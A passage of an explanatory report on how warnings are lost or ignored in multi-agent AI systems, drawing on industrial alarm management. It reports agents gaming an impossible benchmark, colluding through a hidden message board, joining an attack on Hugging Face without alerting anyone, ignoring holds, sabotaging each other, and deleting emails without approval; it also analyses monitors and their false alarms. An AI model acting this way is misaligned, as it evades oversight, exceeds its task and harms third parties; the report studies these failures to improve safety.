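Even a justified alarm can sound too often. If waves in the tank keep pushing the level above and below 8.5 meters, the alarm will repeatedly switch on and off, which engineers call chattering. A deadband reduces this by making the alarm sound at 8.5 meters but clear only when the level falls below, say, 8.4. If the deadband is too wide, the alarm stays on long after the problem has gone, and operators learn to ignore it. This would happen if the alarm cleared only below 6 meters in a tank that normally sits at 7.

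Delays work as they do on hospital monitors. For this tank, a 30-second delay would filter out the waves and use up little of the 15 minutes, but it could be far too long for a compressor that destroys itself within a minute. As ISA points out, deadbands and delays mean that an alarm can be active when its condition is false, or inactive when it is true.

Shelving lets an operator temporarily hide a nuisance alarm. The alarm leaves the list and stays silent until it is unshelved, so a real overflow during that time would go unannounced. A time limit protects against the operator forgetting to unshelve it. Shelving can also make the statistics look better than they should, because hiding a stale alarm lowers the count without fixing anything. VanCamp therefore advises managers to review the hidden alarms along with the stale ones.

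Software can suppress alarms automatically according to the plant's state. When staff stop a pump, it turns off the pump's low-flow alarm, because low flow is now normal. After an emergency shutdown, it can hide the dozens of alarms that any shutdown produces. *Alarm Management* (2022), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, describes both methods.

Suppressing alarms is dangerous because the software may be wrong about the plant's state. At Milford Haven the control system showed a shut valve as open, and at Three Mile Island an indicator light showed the command sent to a valve instead of the valve's position. Suppression logic that relied on either signal could have silenced the alarm that would have revealed the mistake. The Norwegian guide *Principles for alarm systems design* calls for a set of "key alarms" that includes every important safety alarm and stays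 visible and usable even during an overload.

### How plants perform

Many plants have missed even the average-rate target. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, in Chemical Processing, cites a study of 37 consoles that averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation, with a median of 1.77. HSE's survey had found about five. Peak rates are much higher. At 95% of the consoles in HSE's survey, the monthly peak averaged 31 to 50 alarms in ten minutes. According to VanCamp, peaks above 250 are common in poorly performing systems. Alarms arrived at about that rate in the last minutes at Milford Haven.

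Guy (2016), in *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods*, measured two companies against the standards and found that their share of high-priority alarms was five to six times the recommended level.

A handful of alarms often cause most of the noise. At one petrochemical plant in HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, nine alarms accounted for 85% of the alarm activity. VanCamp writes that in many control systems, ten sources produce about 80% of it. In *Implementing Industry Best Practice Alarm Management*, Snelgar (2015) estimated that fixing the worst alarms at a large site with no earlier alarm program could cut the alarm rate by 40%. None of these results shows whether fixing such alarms helps operators catch more real problems. The hospital trial that lowered the oxygen limit suggests that fewer alarms can also mean more missed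 trouble.

Rationalization is less effective against floods. ISA reports that many plants still struggled with floods after years of trying, and that a static review can lower the average alarm rate while leaving the operator without help when it matters most. A review that looks at each alarm separately may rightly keep all of them, but one power failure can still set off a hundred at once. Controlling floods requires logic that connects alarms to each other and to the state of the plant.

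### Experiment and expert judgment

The target numbers came mainly from committees. VanCamp writes that they rest largely on the practical experience of the participating companies, and he calls for more research on operators. Some experiments came later.

In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010), 39 volunteers ran a simulated oil pipeline. *Chemical Processing*, which describes the participants as students, reports that their response times were the same at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes. They were significantly slower at 20 alarms, but less so when the screen grouped alarms by priority.

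Buddaraju (2011), in *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, then tested 25 professional operators for an hour at a time, at rates from 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. They took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where a new alarm arrived every 20 seconds, so a queue formed. The operators kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on the low-priority ones. That only works if most alarms are low-priority, as they were in this experiment, which used the recommended spread of priorities. Neither experiment isolated the effect of that spread.

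The student experiment gives some support to a flood threshold of ten, and professionals could handle roughly twice that in a simulator. Chemical Processing concludes that the published targets are conservative. But the operators in these experiments had no other duties, while operators in a plant also adjust the process, talk to field staff and keep records. The experiments also timed only the response, whereas the long-run target allows ten minutes to see whether the response worked, so they don't show whether one alarm per ten minutes is the right average.

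At 19 to 26 seconds per alarm, the two operators at Milford Haven could have dealt with between 50 and 70 of the 275 alarms they received in 11 minutes.

A separate experiment by Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, suggests that target alarms are harder to detect when items arrive faster. Participants watched for the targets in a stream with a new item every one, four or eight seconds. The rate affected detection, but the proportion of targets did not. This differs from the findings on unreliable alarms in the previous section, although picking out a target is a different task from deciding whether to believe an alarm.

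Other parts of the guidance have weaker support. EEMUA 191 recommends a questionnaire in which operators rate each alarm on five levels from "action" to "nuisance". Atkinson had qualified operators rate the same alarms in a realistic simulator, 13 of them in one scenario and six in another. Their agreement was 0.175 in the first scenario and 0.196 in the second, on a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. All 13 agreed that one alarm called for action, but their ratings of another covered all five levels. The questionnaire's inventors had described its scoring weights as "fairly arbitrary", and Atkinson found that EEMUA dropped this caveat when it adopted the questionnaire.

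This is a problem for rationalization, which depends on similar judgments. A team that discusses each alarm and writes down the response may well do better than individuals filling in a form, but Atkinson didn't test that. He also notes that safety studies often assume, without any real justification, that operators will fail to respond properly to one alarm in ten.

### Applying the rules to AI agents

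The definition of an alarm applies almost unchanged to multi-agent systems. In the database migration, the designers would ask what the orchestrator should do about each warning, and by when. They would log the outdated library for later and treat the missing customer records as an alarm.

A written record for each kind of warning would also help, at least for checks the designers know about beforehand. For the backup check, the consequence is permanent loss of records and the response is to stop the deletion. The time available to respond is harder to fill in. An engineer can calculate how fast a tank fills, but the time before subagent 2 deletes the old database depends on a schedule the orchestrator may draw up that day. The designers could avoid this problem by making the deletion wait until the backup check has passed, just as a plant may fit an automatic shutoff where an operator would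 be too slow.

Developers shouldn't copy the target rates, because they reflect how fast people work, and the IChemE Safety Centre tells even smaller plants and other industries to adjust them. Developers can still use the underlying method, which is to measure how long the receiver takes to handle each warning and compare that with how often warnings arrive, both on average and in the busiest minutes.

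Replaying old logs should be easier in an agent system than in a plant, because agent software can record every message. A developer could apply a new filter to last month's warnings and see which ones it would have removed. The replay wouldn't show how the orchestrator would have behaved with fewer interruptions, since its later decisions depend on what it has already read.

Suppression by state works well for some monitors. The command monitor in the example could avoid that false alarm by allowing access to the password table while subagent 4 is moving passwords. But this rule would also hide a real problem if subagent 4 copied the passwords somewhere it shouldn't. A narrower rule would allow only copying to the new server, and only until the task ends.

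Engineers can find a plant's worst alarms from a month of data because the equipment stays in place for years, but a subagent may exist for ten minutes and never appear again. Developers would have to collect statistics by type of task or warning instead, and a change of model or instructions could make the old figures misleading.

Agents also write their warnings as free text. A plant's software can link two alarms from the same sensor to the same problem and detect when the reading returns to normal. If one subagent wrote "backup incomplete" and another wrote "customer totals don't match" about the same fault, ordinary code wouldn't link the two warnings. It also couldn't detect when the fault had cleared, and deadbands and delays need that information. Developers can ask for fixed fields such as the affected resource and the deadline, but the subagent still has to choose what to put in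 them.

The hardest difference is that nobody can list an agent's faults in advance. Plant engineers miss hazards too, but they work from drawings of equipment that can fail in a fairly limited number of ways. A subagent may misread its task, invent a file or undo another agent's work, and a system that accepts only pre-approved types of warning would reject a report of anything new. An "other" category would let such reports through, but with no agreed response, time limit or priority, so the orchestrator would have to work these out under time pressure.

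## How critical warnings get lost between AI agents

When a multi-agent run goes wrong, there is often no crash or error message to show for it. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), which describes a test suite for multi-agent systems, faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal. Developers who want to know what became of a warning therefore have to read the logs. If subagent 5's warning about the incomplete backup fails to save the customer records in the database migration, the logs might show one of these patterns:

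| What happened to the warning | What the logs show |
|---|---|
| Subagent 5 never sent it | The missing records appear in subagent 5's own transcript but in none of its messages |
| It got lost on the way | An early message mentions the missing records, but the summary the orchestrator now works from does not |
| Other text outweighed it | The warning is in the orchestrator's context, but the orchestrator's reasoning relies on the other subagents' reports of success |
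| The orchestrator did nothing about it | The orchestrator acknowledges the warning, and subagent 2 deletes the old database anyway |

### How often agents withhold or ignore information

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and sorted the failures into 14 types with help from six expert annotators. Several later studies build on this classification. Withheld information made up 0.85% of the labeled failures, and ignoring another agent's input made up 1.90%.

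Those figures can't really show that lost warnings are a minor problem, because they are shares of all failures and so depend on how often everything else went wrong. They also come from models that are now old. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that Cemri and colleagues studied systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. In a shared workspace, an agent can sometimes find what another agent failed to mention, but it can't find what a subagent keeps in its own context window.

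*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the same 14 types to conversations between small open models, and reports withheld information in 18.5% of them. That figure can't be compared directly with 0.85%, because it is a share of conversations and one conversation can have several labels. The AI model that assigned the labels also seems to have been strict, since it marked 88% of the conversations as having some fault in specification or system design. The effect of training is more informative, because the trained models ignored their teammates' input less often but still withheld information in 18.7% of conversations.

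Neither study measured the share of necessary warnings that agents failed to send, which is the number a designer would want.

### Warnings that nobody sends

A subagent may not report a fact because it doesn't realize that anyone else needs it. Reid and colleagues use "deficient theory of mind" for cases where an agent acts on wrong assumptions about what other agents know or are trying to do. Subagent 5 might assume that the orchestrator already knows about the backup, or that the old database will stay online for weeks.

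Telling subagents to report such things helps only if the instruction reaches them. Garg found that his subagents followed the skills (instructions for a particular kind of work) active in the main session only if the orchestrator passed them on explicitly. He had assumed they would follow them automatically. A standing order to report any sign of data loss could fail to reach subagent 5 in the same way.

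Anthropic tested whether agents recognize that a fact only they know is decisive. In each episode, four agents discussed two options, such as two investments, and then voted. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, but individual agents also had facts that nobody else knew, which should have decided the vote for the right one. This setup, called a hidden profile, comes from research on human groups, which tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

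Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model. In groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents, a majority chose the right option in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A coin toss would have been right half the time, so the shared facts were leading most groups to the wrong answer. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the questions weren't too hard.

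A group could fail because its members didn't share their private facts, or because they shared them but didn't persuade the others. Anthropic's score covers the whole process, so it doesn't show how much each cause contributed. The groups also consisted of equals who voted, whereas an orchestrator could ask each subagent for anything that might change the plan. That might well bring out more private facts, but the experiment didn't test it.

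A subagent may also stay silent because other agents are doing the same thing it is. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done, and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

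OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. Many had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw could not lead to the flag, and they began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages by creating directories whose names were the messages. About 1,200 agents used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the benchmark would score their work. METR found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined partly because they thought it would help the group and partly from a general inclination to help their peers.

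No agent is known to have told a person. Platformer reports that METR searched the transcripts and found three to six agents that briefly considered alerting someone, but none of them did. The count is approximate because METR relied on AI classifiers to search about 1,300 very long transcripts. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, also knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group.

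OpenAI had intentionally switched off its monitoring systems for these tests, as Anderson notes, so the agents were the main possible source of a warning. These agents were an unusual sample, because OpenAI had used models with weakened refusals on cybersecurity tasks, and an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Other agents might have been more willing to report what they saw. But OpenAI believes that training these models to work as subagents was an important reason they deferred to other agents. If so, the training that makes subagents useful may also make them less likely to object.

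People saw an early symptom of the problem on July 4, when the agents' traffic caused an outage in the package store and OpenAI began a security investigation. Two days later, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased an earlier message board that, according to Anderson, the company hadn't detected. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day the agents were leaving messages again. Before the switch, a report from a single agent could have shown the investigators what the traffic was for.

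Agents do sometimes ask for help. In another experiment, Anthropic asked three agents to convert the same program into three different languages, without telling them about each other. They sabotaged each other's work. In many of the episodes that ended in a truce, the agents also explained the conflict and asked a person to step in, though the damage had usually begun by then.

### Warnings lost on the way

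A warning that a subagent sends may pass through several summaries. The subagent condenses its findings for the orchestrator. When the orchestrator's context window fills, software replaces the older text with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Qualifications are easy to leave out because the summary still makes sense without them.

The agents on OpenAI's message board inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. When one agent handed its work to another, it described the scorer as "STRICT_CAUSAL" in its message without saying this was a guess. It also sent a file of notes, which may have explained the reasoning. Still, hundreds of agents went on to look for ways around the check, which OpenAI had never put in place.

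*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar fault in agents that worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents produced a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

Compaction can remove a warning even after the orchestrator has read it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on a reported incident in which an agent deleted emails. The researchers asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. Once the agent's context exceeded 100,000 tokens, software compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorize any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterward it deleted emails without approval in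 30.

The instruction survived compaction in 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails without approval in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was lost. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction therefore explains much of the problem, but an agent can also disobey an instruction that is still in its context.

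Wang and colleagues then planted similar instructions in long chats, research sessions and sessions with software tools. The compaction methods they tested kept an average of 17% of the instructions. In the tool sessions, some methods kept about 90% when contexts were 10,000 tokens long, but the share fell as contexts grew. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the instructions in one setting and 6.7% in another.

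Stronger models have a similar problem. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) describes tests of frontier agents on long, realistic tasks. Compaction kept what the agents could read again from disk but dropped some of the rules they had no way to reread. For the two models with million-token windows, task scores hardly changed whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. A developer who watches only task scores could easily miss the lost rules.

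All of these tests concern instructions from users. Nobody seems to have published an experiment or an incident report in which compaction removed a subagent's warning. Warnings are probably vulnerable too, because a warning is also a short piece of text that the task can continue without. Compaction is unlikely to matter in the database migration, which leaves only four minutes. If subagent 2 were going to delete the old database that evening, the orchestrator might compact its context several times before then.

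The most effective remedy in these tests was to keep the instructions out of the summary. Wang and colleagues had a separate component copy them from the conversation and add them back after compaction, which preserved more than 90% of them. Asking the summarizer to look out for instructions worked less well, preserving fewer than 40% in long chats. Developers could do the same with warnings by storing unresolved ones in a list outside the context window and adding the list back after every compaction. This would also offer some protection against attacks. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes how an attacker can influence compaction so that a legitimate rule disappears.

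### Warnings that other text outweighs

A warning can also have too little effect while it is still in the orchestrator's context. *Governance Decay* distinguishes between rules that compaction deletes and rules that a model neglects in a long context. It cites work by Gamage (2026) in which models broke rules about what not to do more often as conversations grew longer. Developers can tell the two failures apart by checking whether the text was still in the context window when the model made its decision. Keeping a list of warnings outside the window protects against deletion, but the model may still give a warning too little weight.

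The OpenAI agents' message board became so crowded that the list of top-level messages alone reached 14 megabytes. METR found that this led some agents to create separate mailboxes and ask others to write to them there. The first mailbox never received a message. Mailboxes did catch on later, but until then a message addressed to a particular agent could go unnoticed.

Agreement among other agents can outweigh a warning too. Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them independently. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analyzed 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds, on tasks ranging from medical questions to coding. Agents failed to correct an error or settled on a wrong consensus more often than they failed because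 of isolated mistakes in the first round, and many of the failures appeared only after agents had seen each other's answers. Pitre and colleagues found that groups ignored dissent and suppressed correct minority answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* includes a case in which agents criticized each other's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared.

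These studies looked at failures, so they don't show how often a group talked a member out of a mistake. Their agents were also mostly working on the same question, whereas an orchestrator's subagents usually work on different ones, which makes apparent agreement even less informative. If seven subagents report success and subagent 5 reports missing records, the seven reports don't contradict the warning, because none of those subagents checked the backup. An orchestrator that reads all eight reports together might still conclude that the migration is going well.

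Pitre and colleagues recommend preserving minority signals and checking for uncorrected errors before the group finalizes its answer. For the migration, that could mean requiring the orchestrator to deal with every open warning by name before it allows a deletion, and not accepting a general statement that the project is broadly on track.

### Warnings that change nothing

In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much work agents did after a warning in runs that failed. Their system had an orchestrator, a search agent and an execution agent. Automatic checks raised a warning when the agents repeated themselves, stopped finding new information or had a string of tool errors. The system attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that tests AI assistants at three levels of difficulty.

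Of the 165 runs, 67 failed to produce a usable answer, and 56 of those contained at least one warning. On average, those 56 runs used 58% of their tokens after the first warning. The average was 55% for the easiest questions, 64% for the middle level and 47% for the hardest.

The figures show that more than half of the spending came after the system had evidence of trouble. The orchestrator may have ignored its warnings, but Li and colleagues don't say whether it saw them in these runs.

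Stopping every run at its first warning would have been too crude, because the published counts imply that 27 of the 83 runs that raised a warning still produced a usable answer. The warnings therefore predicted failure with 84% recall and 67% precision. "Usable" is a low bar, since it meant only that the orchestrator had marked its final answer as usable. When Li and colleagues had an AI model grade 30 usable answers, it judged 12 correct.

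They also tried responding to the warnings in a pilot with ten questions of middle difficulty. A warning about repetition made the system vary its searches, and a warning about missing evidence made it open a source before answering. The share of tokens used after the first warning fell from 64% to 30%, but the 64% is an average over many runs, while the 30% comes from the only run in the pilot that raised a warning and failed. Eight of the ten questions got usable answers, compared with 62% of the middle-difficulty questions in the main test. If the new policy made no difference, a result at least that good would still occur about one time in five. The idea is sensible, but the pilot gives almost no evidence that it works.

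An agent can also disregard a warning because nothing forces it to comply. The OpenAI agents developed "HOLD" and "VETO" messages to stop each other from changing shared files at the wrong moment, which sometimes worked. In one case, an agent stopped responding and a file it was responsible for disappeared. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file.

In other cases the system failed. One agent announced a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that someone had overwritten shared files despite its hold. METR quotes the reasoning of an agent that obeyed a hold but noted that many others were violating it.

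A veto period is useful only if it gives the other agents enough time to read the proposal and reply, and silence may just mean that none of them has seen it. Similarly, an orchestrator that only tells a subagent to wait depends on the subagent reading and following the instruction, so withdrawing the subagent's database access is safer.

### Why trusting every warning doesn't work

Telling agents to take every warning seriously could lead them to believe false ones. Anthropic tested the effects of believing too much in an experiment where an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts sent it reports, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict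 an honest scout's report.

Anthropic compared the agents with a simple policy of trusting every scout and with one that excluded the lying scout as soon as two others contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second policy. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Claude Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

The hidden-profile groups failed when they gave too little weight to a lone dissenter, and the agents with scouts failed when they gave too much weight to a bad source. Anthropic concludes that simply making a model more trusting or more skeptical would reduce one of these errors but increase the other. Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, so a better model can reduce both errors by judging more accurately whom to believe. An instruction to heed all warnings doesn't improve the model's judgment, and it would make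 the orchestrator stop work for every false alarm.

Agents in the scout experiment had a way to catch the liar that an orchestrator often lacks, because subagents with separate tasks produce few overlapping reports and a false one may never be contradicted. In many cases, the orchestrator can still check the facts directly. If the deletion waits for the result, the orchestrator can count the records in the backup itself and doesn't need to know whether subagent 5 is generally reliable.

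Agents also need to know who sent a message. On the OpenAI message board, any agent could post under any name, and one accidentally impersonated another and triggered a process on that agent's behalf. The agents responded by signing important messages cryptographically. At least 19 of them posted signing keys, but METR found one agent that apparently acted on a signed message without verifying the signature. Even a valid signature proves only who sent a warning, and the sender may be mistaken.

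Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* that OpenAI plans to train its models to distrust instructions from other agents that arrive outside sanctioned channels. This should make it harder for bad behavior to spread, but it could also lead a model to dismiss a genuine warning that arrives in an unexpected place, such as a comment in a shared file. Developers who use models trained this way would need to give subagents a recognized channel for warnings and tell the orchestrator about it.

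### Alarm fatigue in language models

The evidence is mixed on whether useless alarms slow nurses' later responses. There seems to be no direct evidence for language models, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives a model the same true warning after different numbers of false ones.

The scout experiment comes closest to testing alarm fatigue in models, but the weaker models made the opposite mistake. They kept relying on a source after it had misled them, whereas a nurse might stop listening to a faulty monitor. This doesn't show that models are immune to alarm fatigue, because the agent needed the scouts' reports to make its next decision and couldn't ignore them all. An orchestrator can continue its task without acting on a warning, which may make warnings easier to discount.

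False alarms also occurred on the OpenAI message board. Some agents set up scripts to alert the others when the scorer read their flag, and several set off the alert by touching the flag themselves. They apologized and posted corrections. METR doesn't report whether the other agents paid less attention to later alerts.

If an orchestrator responded less often after many false warnings, it might be correctly discounting an unreliable detector, or the old warnings might be cluttering its context. Its behavior would most resemble desensitization if it discounted warnings in general, including those from a different, reliable monitor.

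An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by replacing the false warnings with unrelated text of the same length, and by having the true warning come from a new source. If the unrelated text did as much harm as the false warnings, clutter would be the likely cause. If the orchestrator also ignored the new source, it would be treating the false warnings as evidence about warnings in general.

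## Deciding whether a warning should be raised

Every warning takes up some of its receiver's attention, whether or not it is right. Whoever sets the rules for sending warnings has to weigh that attention against the harm a warning could prevent.

### The expected-cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a warning is right, *L* the loss that timely action would avert if it is, and *c* the cost of handling the warning. Sending it costs *c* every time and saves *L* in a share *p* of cases, so it is worth sending when

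*p* × *L* > *c*

Dividing by *L* gives a threshold of *c*/*L*, and the warning should be sent if *p* is greater than this. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces such rules to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer.

Applied to the six warnings in the database migration, with invented figures, the rule gives:

| Warning | Chance it is right | Loss averted if right | Expected benefit |
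|---|---|---|---|
| Missing customer records | 60% | $200,000 | $120,000 |
| Unauthorized password access | 1% | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Postal codes in the wrong format | 95% | $60 | $57 |
| 80% of budget used | 100% | $40 | $40 |
| Slower search | 90% | $20 | $18 |
| Outdated library | 100% | $0 | $0 |

If the orchestrator is idle, handling a warning might cost $1 of computing time. Every warning would then be worth sending except the one about the library, because nothing can be done about it during the migration.

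The threshold rises when the orchestrator is busy. Suppose it has time for only two warnings before 14:04. Handling the postal codes would bring in $57, but the orchestrator would have to drop either the missing records or the password warning, which would cost at least $1,000. When a receiver has no spare time, the cost of handling one more warning is the benefit of the warning it displaces.

The password warning easily passes, even though it is almost certainly false. With a loss of $100,000 and a handling cost of $10, the threshold is one in 10,000, so the rule would accept 9,999 false alarms for each real problem. At 45 seconds each, they would take 125 hours to handle. If they all arrived in one week, they would use up most of the orchestrator's time, and handling each one would cost far more than $10. A large loss justifies many false alarms only while the receiver has time to handle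 them. The loss estimate, like the priority of a plant alarm, shouldn't be based on the worst imaginable outcome.

So far the rule assumes that the receiver always fixes the problem. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops that assumption for a junior agent that can hand its task to a stronger one. If we ignore the cost of the junior agent's remaining work, it should hand over when its own chance of success is below *q* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is the stronger agent's chance of success. For example, if an error costs *L* = $100, a handover costs *c* = $10 and the stronger agent succeeds 95% of the time, the junior agent should hand over below 85%. If overload cuts the stronger agent's success rate to 75%, that threshold falls to 65%. Overload also makes the stronger agent's time more valuable, which raises *c* and lowers the threshold further.

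A sender can also wait for more evidence. Shaikh proves that the best policy is then still a threshold, but the threshold changes with the number of steps left. The proof assumes that, given the eventual outcome, each new piece of evidence is independent of the earlier ones, which Shaikh calls an idealization. A first test, in which a small coding model could hand over to a larger one, used a constant threshold, so it didn't test the changing one.

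Waiting is useful only if the new evidence could change the decision. Even if handling the backup warning cost $1,000, the threshold for raising it would be 0.5%. Subagent 5 could use one of its four minutes to recount the records, but staying silent would be the better choice only if the recount lowered the probability from 60% to below 0.5%.

### Why most warnings about rare problems are false

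Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 actions a day, of which 5 are critical. It flags 95% of the critical actions (its recall) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). On an average day it raises about 105 warnings, 4.75 for critical actions and 99.95 for harmless ones, so its precision, the share of warnings that are real, is about 4.5%.

Raising the monitor's recall to 99% would barely change its precision, which would be 4.7%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 32%, because nearly all the warnings come from the 9,995 harmless actions.

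One remedy is a second check that examines only the actions the first one flagged. It can be slower and more expensive, since it has 105 actions to read and not 10,000. If it has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the daily averages are:

| | Critical actions | Harmless actions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 5 | 9,995 | |
| Flagged by the first check | 4.75 | 99.95 | 4.5% |
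| Confirmed by the second check | 4.28 | 5.00 | 46% |

About 9 warnings remain, and nearly half are real. However, overall recall falls to 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90), so the system misses about five critical actions a week, up from fewer than two.

The expected-cost rule can determine whether the second check is worthwhile. The check removes about 95 false alarms a day but also loses about one real warning every two days, so it removes about 200 false alarms for each real warning lost. At 45 seconds each, 200 false alarms take two and a half hours to handle. If catching one critical action is worth more than that time, and the receiver can spare the 79 minutes a day needed to handle 105 warnings, it should get all 105.

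### When two checks make the same mistakes

These figures assume that the two checks make mistakes independently, meaning that the second is no more likely to flag a harmless action if the first has flagged it. Two language models that read the same text may well flag the same harmless commands. If the second check confirmed half of the first one's false alarms, about 54 warnings a day would remain and only 8% would be real.

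In this arrangement, it matters less whether the two checks miss the same real problems. The second check runs only on the first one's warnings, so it can't catch anything the first one missed, and overall recall stays between 85% and 90% however much their misses overlap.

Overlap matters far more when either check can raise a warning on its own. If their misses were independent, the two checks would miss only 0.5% of critical actions but raise about 595 false alarms a day. If the second check missed everything the first one missed, the pair would still miss 5%, and the second check would add only false alarms.

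Models from different companies can make many of the same errors. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models from different companies to predict whether coding agents would succeed at 100 difficult programming tasks. Before the agents started, all three models made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the researchers showed the models the finished work and told them to look for bugs, the three agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. Using different companies' models did not make the predictions independent, and changing the instructions and evidence did more to make them differ.

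### Fixed rules and trained monitors

A fixed rule suits any problem that designers can describe exactly, such as a delete command issued before the backup check has passed. It takes almost no computing power to run, and it can also work for vaguer problems, as with Li and colleagues' automatic checks for repetition and tool errors. But a fixed rule misses anything its designers did not foresee.

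A trained monitor can recognize problems that nobody has described in advance. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents one that reads everything up to the current point after each step of a multi-agent run. It then either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that names the step and agent at fault. It looks for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned a failed run into a successful one.

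The researchers collected 2,272 runs in mathematics, coding and web research, about half of them failures. Some failures occurred naturally, and an AI model located the decisive error in each. The researchers created the others by inserting a mistake into a successful run. They trained a small open model on pairs of partial runs, one ending just before the decisive error and the other just after it. Then they rewarded the model for naming the right step and agent.

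On 332 runs held back for testing, AgentForesight raised a false alarm in 4 of the 169 successful runs, or 2.4%. It named the exact step of the decisive error in 59.5% of the failed runs, and its scores imply that it raised an alarm at some step in about 79% of them. The other auditors compared, which were general-purpose models without this training, raised false alarms in 43% to 98% of successful runs and located between 10% and 54% of the errors exactly. AgentForesight took about one second per verdict, compared with 26 seconds for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most accurate of the others.

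Exact-F1, the main score Zhang and colleagues report, leaves out false alarms in successful runs, so a designer should look at the false-alarm rate separately. Four false alarms are too few to measure that rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 6%.

The test also contained far more failures than most working systems would. If one run in 100 failed, 10,000 runs would produce about 79 correct alarms and 234 false ones, a precision of 25%. Longer runs would raise more false alarms, because each verdict is another chance for one. The runs averaged 11.5 steps, so the false-alarm rate of 2.4% per run corresponds to about 0.2% per step. If errors were independent from step to step, a successful run of 100 steps would have nearly a one-in-five chance of a false alarm.

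In three of the four false alarms, a checking agent's tool reported that an answer was wrong, and AgentForesight raised the alarm before the agent found that the answer was right. A short delay, like those on plant alarms, might have prevented these three.

The evidence is weaker outside the researchers' own dataset. On Who&When, a benchmark made up entirely of failed runs, AgentForesight identified the right step 58% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4.1. These percentages cannot be based on the same number of runs, so they presumably exclude runs in which an auditor raised no alarm. Some of AgentForesight's lead may come from raising fewer alarms.

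### Asking agents how confident they are

The easiest signal to obtain is the subagent's own estimate of how likely its work is to succeed. The system could send a warning whenever that estimate falls below, say, 70%.

Such estimates are calibrated if they match how often the agent succeeds, so that it succeeds at 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. They discriminate if successful tasks get higher estimates than failed ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that one property doesn't guarantee the other. An agent that succeeds at 60% of its tasks and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates can't show which tasks to check.

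Kaddour and colleagues found poor calibration when each model reviewed finished work by an agent built on the same model:

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

In these reviews, a rule that sent a warning when the estimate was below 70% would have caught only 28% of the failed tasks. When the researchers told the reviewers to look for bugs, the same rule would have caught 55%, but those reviews cost about twice as much.

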